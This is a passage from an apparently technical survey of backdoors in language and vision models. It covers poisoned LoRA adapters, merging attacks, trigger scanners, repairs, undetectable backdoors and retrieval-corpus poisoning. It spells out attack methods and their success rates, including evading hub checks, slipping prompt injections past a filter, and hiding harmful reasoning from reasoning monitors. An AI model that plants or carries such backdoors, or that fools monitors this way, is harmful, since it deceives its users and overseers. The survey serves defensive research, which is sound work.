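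Pawlak and colleagues then strengthened the attack. They calculated several backdoor vectors by comparing one backdoored model with different clean ones, and kept only the weights whose change had the same sign in every comparison. This raised BadMerging's success rate to 97.2% and 99.99%. The consistent signs mattered, because keeping the same number of weights at random gave only 35.9% and 92.6%.

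They attribute BadMerging's resilience to its patch, which exploits a weakness already present in the base model. Such a patch can work even on a merge of only clean models. It also makes different attacks resemble one another. BadMerging's backdoor vectors had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets.

Because of this resemblance, a defender can try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, calculates its vector and subtracts it from the merged model. This modestly reduced BadMerging's success rate, from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100. The strengthened attack still succeeded 94.7% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

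Yang and colleagues tried resetting suspicious weights to their values in the base model. They looked for weights that were especially sensitive to artificial disturbances of the input, because they expected a backdoored model to react to such disturbances much as it reacts to the trigger. Resetting these weights reduced attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

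A much stronger result came in June 2026. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that the weights behind a backdoor overlap too much with useful ones for simple subtraction to work. Their defence trains an additional model and merges it in:

$$\theta'_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{\text{anti}}$$

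To train the additional model, they first learn a disturbance that, like a real trigger, strongly changes the merged model's features but leaves an image's content recognisable. They then teach the additional model to label disturbed images correctly. During training, they also check mixtures of its features with the merged model's, so that the protection holds for a range of values of $\alpha$.

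The defence cut BadMerging's attack success from 98.42% to 0.49%, while average clean accuracy fell from 63.62% to 58.67%. The subtraction method left attack success at 64.18% and accuracy at 42.85% in the same test. When the researchers redesigned the attack to get around their defence, it succeeded only 2.38% of the time. The defence's advantage was smaller against LoBAM, an attack that uses LoRA adapters. Two general methods that make a model less sensitive to small weight changes reduced LoBAM's success about as much, with slightly lower accuracy.

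The loss in accuracy averaged five points but varied widely between tasks. Accuracy barely changed on pets, everyday objects and scenes, but fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on road signs. The defence needs its own dataset, and the researchers used 10,000 images from ImageNet, which consists mostly of ordinary photographs. A defender with more suitable images might lose less accuracy.

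All these merging experiments used image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to extend to text generation but did not test this, and Pawlak and colleagues also leave language models to later work. The federated experiments are therefore better evidence about language models. The merging experiments mainly show how a backdoor can survive when the attacker doesn't know the merging coefficient.

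## A backdoored adapter downloaded from a public hub

An attacker who publishes a single adapter doesn't need a backdoor that survives averaging, but does have to persuade people to download the file.

### From the maker to the user

The maker trains an adapter on a public base model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and uploads it to a hub such as Hugging Face with a description. The user downloads the file and adds it to a copy of the same base model. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,909 shared adapters for one Llama 2 model on Hugging Face in May 2025, 96% of them LoRAs. People also exchange adapters in private groups, for instance to give a chatbot the personality of a fictional character.

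Few people would download a whole language model from a stranger when well-known companies give good ones away. A stranger's adapter is more tempting because it may add a skill or character that no company offers. It is also easy to try. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model, and popular software can swap adapters while the model is running. Many users run the model and adapter on their own computers, where no company watches the output.

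The attacker therefore needs an adapter that is good at its advertised task. *JailbreakLoRA* points out that most earlier attacks aimed for high success rates and neglected this requirement.

### What the user can check

| Check | What the user learns | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the base model's hash with the official one | Whether anyone has altered the base model | Anything in the adapter |
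| Look at the adapter's file format | Whether loading the file could run hidden code | Behaviour stored in the weights |
| Read the configuration file | The rank, and which matrices the adapter changes | What the changes do |
| Run a benchmark for the advertised task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Behaviour after a trigger |
| Try suspicious phrases | The response to those phrases | The response to all others |

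Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry ordinary malware. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes this from the danger of behaviour embedded in the weights, which remains even if the user trusts the file format and all the surrounding software.

The user usually can't verify who made the adapter, what data it learned from or how it was trained. The maker controls all of these and can run the same benchmarks as the user before uploading it. An adapter that weakens the model's safety training isn't necessarily malicious, since Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can do this too.

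### Why a backdoor can travel with a useful skill

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this route, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, which was the first version of the *LoRATK* paper. They worked with two adapters for Llama-2-7B, a coding assistant trained on about 20,000 examples and a maths solver trained on about 800. One of their backdoors made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Poisoned examples equal to 1% to 2% of the original training data were enough to plant it, or about 8 to 16 examples for the maths solver.

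With the coding adapter, the share of answers about OpenAI that mentioned Amazon rose from 0% to 85%. The model scored 19.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 19.8% with the clean adapter and 17.4% with no adapter. With the maths adapter, the insertion rate reached 92.5%, again with little change in the benchmark score. All the reported insertion rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had about 40 questions, too few for small differences between rates to mean much.

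The researchers then removed parts of the poisoned maths adapter to find where the backdoor was. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and an adapter can change the matrices in either or both. The feed-forward part processes each token's information separately. Without its feed-forward part, the maths adapter inserted "Amazon" in 35% of answers, down from 92.5%. Its maths score was 30.5%, about the same as the clean adapter's 30.2%. Removing any one of the four attention matrices left the insertion rate between 75% and 95%.

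In this adapter, then, the useful skill depended mostly on the attention matrices and the backdoor mostly on the feed-forward ones. This suggested that an attacker could train a backdoor separately and add it to a useful adapter that somebody else had made. Liu and colleagues did this by adding the two adapters' thin matrices. If $B_u A_u$ is the useful weight change and $B_p A_p$ the poisoned one, the result is

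$$(B_u + B_p)(A_u + A_p) = B_u A_u + B_p A_p + B_u A_p + B_p A_u$$

The first two terms are the two original changes at full strength. The last two are mixtures that neither adapter learned, and they could interfere with both the skill and the backdoor. These mixtures appear only where both adapters change the same matrix. If the useful adapter changes only attention and the poisoned one changes only the feed-forward part, there are no mixtures and both original changes stay intact. Even with the mixtures, the combined maths adapter inserted "Amazon" 90% of the time and scored 29.9% on maths.

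The 2025 version tested newer models and made this separation part of the attack. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, averaged over useful adapters that change five different sets of matrices.

| Method | Score on the useful task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful adapter alone | 87.5% | – |
| Train one adapter on useful and poisoned data together | 87.4% | 99.7% |
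| Fine-tune an existing adapter on poisoned data | 41.3% | 99.8% |
| Merge a poisoned adapter that changes the same matrices | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Merge a poisoned adapter that changes only feed-forward matrices | 84.8% | 95.8% |

Training on both datasets together gives the best result, but the attacker has to repeat it for every new skill. The feed-forward adapter needs training only once for each base model, and the attacker can then merge it with many different downloaded adapters. But merging can noticeably weaken the useful adapter. On a programming benchmark, its score fell from 43.7% to an average of 34.9%. A careful user might notice the loss if the adapter's maker had advertised the original score.

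Adding feed-forward matrices to an attention-only adapter also shows up in its configuration file. Typically, fewer than ten harmless adapters had the resulting combination of matrices, so a hub could flag it with few false alarms. The researchers evaded this check by adding the missing attention matrices, which made the adapter's structure look common. The average attack success rate stayed at 95.8%.

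Deleting the feed-forward part of every downloaded adapter would not be a safe defence. When Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on useful and poisoned data together and restricted it to two attention matrices, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The backdoor evidently forms in the feed-forward part when training can change that part, but it can also form elsewhere.

### Twenty-five examples in a security filter

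*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies an adapter that a security-conscious developer might well download. The adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a filter that labels each incoming prompt as harmless or as an attempted prompt injection. The backdoor's trigger is a short citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. An attacker who puts the citation in front of a malicious prompt could get the prompt past the filter.

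The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, put the trigger in front of each copy, changed the label to harmless and added the copies to the set. With 25 poisoned copies, all 60 injection prompts in the test were classified as harmless when they carried the trigger. Clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison. The paper gives the poison rate as 4.2%, although 25 of 571 examples is 4.4%.

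Training went through this small dataset between five and six times, so the trigger appeared about 140 times in total. Fewer poisoned examples produced a less reliable backdoor, and the number needed depended on the size of the base model.

| Poisoned examples | Success with the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Success with the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% |
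| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The other figures are averages of three runs. In the smaller model, success passed 90% at 23 examples, but between 18 and 22 it varied widely from run to run. Lelle concludes that some injection prompts work better as poison than others. This is plausible, but each run also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

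The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. The paper's introduction reports that five gave the larger model a 58% success rate, but that is the best of three runs, and the other two reached 15.0% and 3.3%. Both models learned from the same clean dataset, so the amount of clean data doesn't explain the difference.

The adapter's rank also affected how well the backdoor worked. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters let through an average of 52.8% of the triggered injections, while rank-16 and rank-32 adapters let through all of them. Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% at every rank. A lower rank may therefore limit a backdoor without hurting the useful task, but Lelle didn't test rank 8 with more than 25 poisoned examples, and an attacker could add more examples or choose a higher rank.

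### Guessing what the model learned

A tester who doesn't know the trigger might try to set off the backdoor with a similar phrase. Lelle therefore put dozens of other phrases in front of the injection prompts to see which ones worked. The table compares the small Qwen model with a Llama model of about the same size, both trained with the same trigger and 25 poisoned examples. The Llama figures average the two runs in which the backdoor worked well and exclude another run, in which the trigger succeeded less than a third of the time.

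| Phrase before the injection prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% | 93.5% |
| Citations of other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 23.5% |
| Citations of other technical standards, with a section number | 20% | 45.5% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 25% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 3% | 20.5% |

Qwen mostly learned to react to the letters "RFC", although Lelle had expected the models to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. Qwen still reacted when the trigger had a different RFC number, different wording or even all capitals, but it reacted much less to other standards.

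Llama reacted to "per", the first word of the trigger. Phrases starting with lowercase "per" worked about nine times in ten, while phrases starting with something else rarely worked. One nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time, which Lelle attributes to how Llama splits words into tokens. The same phrase had almost no effect on Qwen when placed before a prompt.

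This makes probing hard, because trying a few citations doesn't cover citations in general. The choice of token also depends on the base model, so phrases that expose the backdoor in one model may miss it in another trained on the same data. Partial reactions help a little, since a 20% success rate with other standards would stand out against the clean adapter's 0%. But in a Qwen adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, those citations activated the backdoor only 4% of the time, compared with 53% for the trigger itself.

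A different trigger can be harder still to find. Lelle also tried a longer phrase made mostly of common English words, in which the user claimed an administrator's permission. It succeeded 79.4% of the time on average with 25 poisoned examples, and the backdoor didn't respond to any other category of test phrase. (Lelle's detectors, which use either such test phrases or the adapter's weights, belong with the methods for scanning weights.)

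All these results come from one author's study of a narrow classifier. The model had to choose between two words, which is much easier than writing a working command or a convincing false answer. The exact numbers of examples probably won't carry over to other tasks.

### Poisoning an adapter without its training data

An attacker may prefer to copy an adapter that already has users, but its training data is often unavailable. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that about 89% of the adapters they surveyed either came without their data or used a public dataset. The share with unavailable data is lower, since an attacker can download a public dataset.

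Their attack replaces the missing data with the adapter's own answers. A language model writes inputs suited to the adapter's task, and software keeps varying them for as long as new inputs activate unused parts of the adapter. The adapter then supplies the outputs. This took between 330 and 1,520 examples for four public adapters. The attacker poisons up to 30% of the new dataset and trains a second adapter on it. That adapter has a strong backdoor but often does the useful task worse, so the last step blends it with the original:

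$$W_i = w_i\, W_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - w_i)\, W_i^{\text{poisoned}}$$

Here $i$ is one of the adapter's internal units, and an adapter of rank $r$ has $r$ of them for each matrix it changes. The researchers disturbed each unit in turn and measured how much the adapter's output changed. Units that affected the output more got a higher $w_i$ and so kept more of their clean weights, while the backdoor went mainly into the units with a lower $w_i$.

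The method was meant to reduce false triggers, cases in which the payload appears without the trigger. The last column below gives the rate for the simpler method, fine-tuning the original adapter on poisoned data.

| Adapter | Payload | Attack success rate | False triggers | False triggers with simple fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | Calls harmful text safe | 82.4% | 6.8% | 14.9% |
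| Chatbot | Describes a politician negatively | 78.2% | 34.5% | 78.2% |
| Privacy filter | Reveals personal data | 76.6% | 18.2% | 60.9% |
| Medical adviser | Recommends a certain brand | 67.1% | 33.8% | 60.1% |

This is a real improvement, but the backdoor is not well hidden in the medical adviser, which recommends the brand in a third of tests without the trigger. Performance on the useful tasks stayed close to that of the original adapters and was slightly higher for the safety judge and the privacy filter.

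Simply adding a poisoned adapter to the original worked worse here than in *LoRATK*, with success rates from 21.1% to 64.0%. This may be because Chen and colleagues required the poisoned adapter to have the same structure as its target. Three of their four targets changed only attention matrices, so the attacker could not put the backdoor in the feed-forward part. The fourth target, which had feed-forward matrices, had the highest success rate with simple addition.

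### Visible reasoning and code

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a cautious user might check that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an adapter attack that controls both the reasoning and the answer. In its scenario, the attacker advertises the adapter as an improvement to the model's reasoning, and a fixed phrase activates the backdoor.

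Training the model to produce harmful reasoning and a harmful answer together was often unstable, so the researchers trained it in two stages. In the first, the training examples pair triggered requests with harmful answers, but the reasoning is harmless or even argues for a refusal. In the second, the answers stay the same and the reasoning is replaced with text that fits them. Such reasoning is scarce because safety-trained models often refuse to write it, so the researchers started from each harmful answer, generated many possible lines of reasoning, and refined those whose embeddings were closest to the answer's.

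Chang and colleagues report that the attack worked on several open models. The intermediate result may be more troubling for anyone monitoring a model. After the first stage, the model's reasoning can look harmless even when its answer is harmful, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the attack.

A programmer editing code with a model has less reason to type a strange phrase, but the task itself can be the trigger. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used a LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open models. The models behaved normally on every other task tested, but when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they put the payload into every edit. A user who tried such a model on a few personal projects would have no reason to suspect it.

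Such attacks can also be cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works with the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The work took her about an hour and cost less than $100, Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, adds that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely.

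Lelle's small model needed more than ten examples, though the larger one reached 85% with ten. One demonstration can't show how reliably ten examples would work elsewhere. The low cost also helps honest users, who can often afford to train an adapter themselves instead of downloading a stranger's, though they still need training data they can trust.

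## Scanning weights for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a model or an adapter can read every weight in the file but can't tell from the weights which input would activate a backdoor. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all, so a scanner has to narrow the search drastically or look for traces that appear without the trigger.

### From image patches to leaked text

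Trigger reconstruction began with Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign $t$ to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ marks the pixels to change, $\Delta$ holds their new colours, and the last term penalises large patches. If one class needs a far smaller patch than all the others, that class is probably the payload, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

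A scanner can try each of an image classifier's classes in turn, but a language model can write any text, so it has no short list of outputs to try. Tokens also can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, because each token is either present or absent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner, developed at Microsoft, that gets candidate triggers from the suspect model itself instead of searching through all possible phrases.

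Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models leak their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts the model with only the chat-template markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples continuations under 510 different settings. In models with a fixed payload, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

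Next, software groups similar texts, finds character sequences that recur in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It keeps only the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$, and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

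A low score makes a candidate suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces one answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

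Finally, the scanner puts each of the ten best candidates before 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers should differ. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. The scan requires no training or gradients.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves.

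| Payload | Models | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Code with security flaws | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None (clean models) | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses with the fixed sentence, the scanner picked pieces of the payload as its best candidate. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the largest group of strings.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

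The scanner often succeeds without the exact trigger, because backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except a punctuation mark, but it produced the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words could elicit harmful responses.

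For the code payload, the researchers changed the weights of the three terms and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. A user who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and could still miss a payload that neither test measures. The researchers report clean-model results only for the similarity test. One of the five successful candidates for the code payload was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger, and it might have led a clean model to write insecure code too.

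The training conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which made the models more likely to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors from pretraining, and the scanner might do much worse on a model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of web text.

Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to mark a model as its own. An attacker could also train the model not to react to inexact versions of the trigger.

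### Triggers that are not phrases

A search for short, continuous strings is poorly suited to finding triggers such as a topic, a writing style or several tokens spread over different parts of a prompt, as in an attack that *Lethe* (2025) describes.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoored models contained the trigger. They tried the Microsoft team's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

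Their alternative compares the suspect model with a trusted one. They fine-tune the trusted model until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then score each new prompt $x$ by

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

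where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. Prompts with a high score may be close to the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, compared with 3.7 for near misses.

An auditor would have to recognise the pattern from related prompts, so the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They expect any large collection of prompts to contain such groups, but it may lack them when the trigger is an obscure topic.

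Knowing the payload doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed with more realistic models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark with several kinds of attack, reports that some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searching for the backdoor was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training without a planted trigger.

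### Looking for poison in an adapter's weights

Adapters make scanning easier in one way, because a scanner can examine the weight change separately from the base model's weights. A model hub could check thousands of adapters this way without running any of them.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier on the weights of adapters known to be clean or poisoned. The paper reports that the classifier also works on adapter ranks and attacks it was not trained on. The adapters come from PADBench, a library that, according to *Z-PEFT* (2026), contains 13,300 adapters but supplies only two of the four attention matrices for each.

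Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used far fewer inputs. Any weight change $\Delta W$ is a sum of simple changes, each in a single direction, whose strengths are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The researchers expected a rule as simple as "after this trigger, write that word" to concentrate the change in one direction. They measured this with

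$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give $E = 0.8$ and $H = 0.64$, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give $E = 0.4$ and $H = 1.09$. Poison should therefore raise $E$ and lower $H$. The other three statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change and a measure of how many entries are extreme. Computing all five for each of four attention matrices gives 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a score.

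For each of three base models, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then correctly classified all 100 test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. The test was fairly easy, though, because it used the same two types of trigger and the same poison rates as the calibration set. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to spread the weight change over more directions.

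An attacker could avoid detection more simply by leaving the attention matrices alone. *LoRATK* had already shown that a backdoor can sit entirely in the feed-forward matrices, which the 20 statistics don't cover. Lelle found further evidence that a backdoor can depend on these matrices. When he replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix in four consecutive layers of a poisoned adapter with that of a clean adapter, attack success fell from 73.3% to 3.3%. Doing the same with one of the attention matrices never brought it below 46.7%.

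### Why a threshold may fail on another base model

Lelle's weight test covers attention and feed-forward matrices. It calculates how much each matrix's weights changed, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across all 196 matrices. In the small Qwen model, poisoning made the sizes of these changes more uneven. The table compares the two Qwen models, with the statistic in units of 10⁻⁵.

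| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average increase from poison | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.65 |

A threshold of 10.52 perfectly separates poisoned adapters from clean ones in the smaller model but would flag nothing in the larger one. Recalibrating the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the random starting weights affected the 7-billion-parameter model's adapters more than the poison did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried caught only 9 of that model's 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

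Even on the same base model, the threshold depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold calibrated at rank 16 missed all the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. This is easier to fix, since a defender can read the rank from the configuration file and calibrate a threshold for each rank.

In a small Llama model, the unevenness of the changes was no longer useful, but their average size separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle reports results for ten statistics.

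Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that the best single statistic differed between base models. When they compared adapters across families, the base model affected the overall pattern more than the poison did. Concentration was one of the more useful signs in the three-model study but close to chance in Lelle's small Qwen model. The payloads may explain the difference, since forcing a fixed word may need a simpler weight change than reversing a classifier's decision.

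Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. He put each phrase $p$ from a list in front of prompt injections and measured $r_p$, the share that the filter labelled harmless. A backdoor should make a few phrases far more effective than the rest, so he calculated

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \operatorname{mean}_p r_p$$

An adapter counted as suspicious if its gap was above 0.025. This threshold, set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, also worked for the larger Qwen and the small Llama. Their clean adapters had gaps of 0.016 and 0.012, while the poisoned ones ranged from 0.168 to 0.847. Unlike the typical size of a weight change, a share of wrong answers can be compared directly across models.

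The choice of phrases matters more. When the list included other citations of internet standards but not the trigger, the test caught all 30 poisoned adapters in the small Qwen model. When Lelle removed all such citations, it caught 25. The five it missed had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and the weight test caught all five. The gap test failed completely for the longer trigger made of common words. It also requires knowing what counts as a bad answer, which is easy for a filter with two labels but not for a general chatbot.

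Lelle set both thresholds at the highest score among four clean adapters. By symmetry, a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four. A hub would therefore need many more clean adapters for each base model to trust a low false-positive rate. For the behavioural test, the other two base models had only one clean adapter each.

### Repairing a suspect model

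The safest response to a suspicious adapter is to delete it. Repair makes sense when the adapter has a useful skill that would be hard to replace.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tried to weaken backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a "refusal direction" for each layer. They did the same with the adapter attached and found that poisoned adapters shifted this direction more than a clean one did. While the model is running, their patch changes the activation $h_l$ in each of the last eight layers:

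$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \alpha_b\, b_l + \alpha_o\, \hat{o}_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction and $\hat{o}_l$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. The coefficients $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strength. The patch takes less than 20 seconds to make and does not change any weights.

The table gives averages over five attacks on adapters for solving maths problems.

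| Base model | Attack success before | After | Maths accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The patch lowers accuracy by about two points, but the backdoor still works 39% to 50% of the time. Three other methods, including further fine-tuning on clean data, never reduced average attack success by more than 2.5 points. On adapters for commonsense questions, the patch was much less effective with Mistral, where attack success fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

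Stronger settings remove more of the backdoor but damage ordinary performance. In one test, raising both coefficients cut attack success from 22.2% to 10.1% and accuracy from 72.3% to 66.3%. When Huo and colleagues applied the patch to the middle layers, attack success and accuracy both fell to zero. An attacker can also weaken the patch in advance by training the adapter to preserve the base model's refusal directions, which reduced the patch's average relative effect from 55.6% to 21.5%.

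Maths accuracy doesn't show whether the patched model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Steering towards refusal would probably do little against a backdoor that makes the model recommend a brand or lets prompt injections through a filter.

Other repairs try to target the backdoor more directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a known backdoor to remove an unknown one through internal mechanisms that the two share, which is similar to subtracting backdoor vectors in merged models. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which a defender could use to remove the backdoor or block the trigger.

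### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

Their more general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone can check it with a public key, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. The trainer takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and adds a check:

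$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored classifier $\tilde{f}$ and the original $f$. This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but someone who can read the whole program might notice the added signature check.

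The other construction remains hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that first compute random features of the input and then learn only how to combine them. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers in a special way. These numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the trainer's secret.

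The theorem rules out a scanner that can clear every possible model, but it doesn't imply that every backdoor is hard to find. The result for visible weights covers learning with random features, whereas language model training normally adjusts every layer. The attacker must also control either the model's construction or its random numbers, and someone who only posts poisoned documents on the web controls neither.

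Backdoors learned from poisoned examples behave differently from a signature check, which rejects near misses and needs no poisoned examples. Learned backdoors often respond to fragments of the trigger, and the model may leak the examples that taught it the behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

A clean scan is more reassuring when an honest developer may have used poisoned data than when the developer is the suspected attacker, because a dishonest developer can choose how to build the backdoor and test it against the same scanner before releasing the model.

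## Five false passages in a knowledge base: PoisonedRAG and its successors

A scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights will find nothing if the attacker has changed only the text the model reads when it answers. A model that would correctly name the chief executive of OpenAI from memory may name Tim Cook after reading in a planted passage that he has taken the job. To some extent, the system's designers want the model to answer from retrieved text rather than memory, since retrieval exists to supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training.

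### Passages that rank high but change no answers

Early work attacked only the retriever. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for a passage $a$ that would match many questions at once. They maximised its average inner product with a set $Q$ of sample questions:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \mathbf{q}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{d}(a')$$

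The attack starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, using gradients to choose each replacement. To cover more subjects, it groups similar questions and makes one passage for each group.

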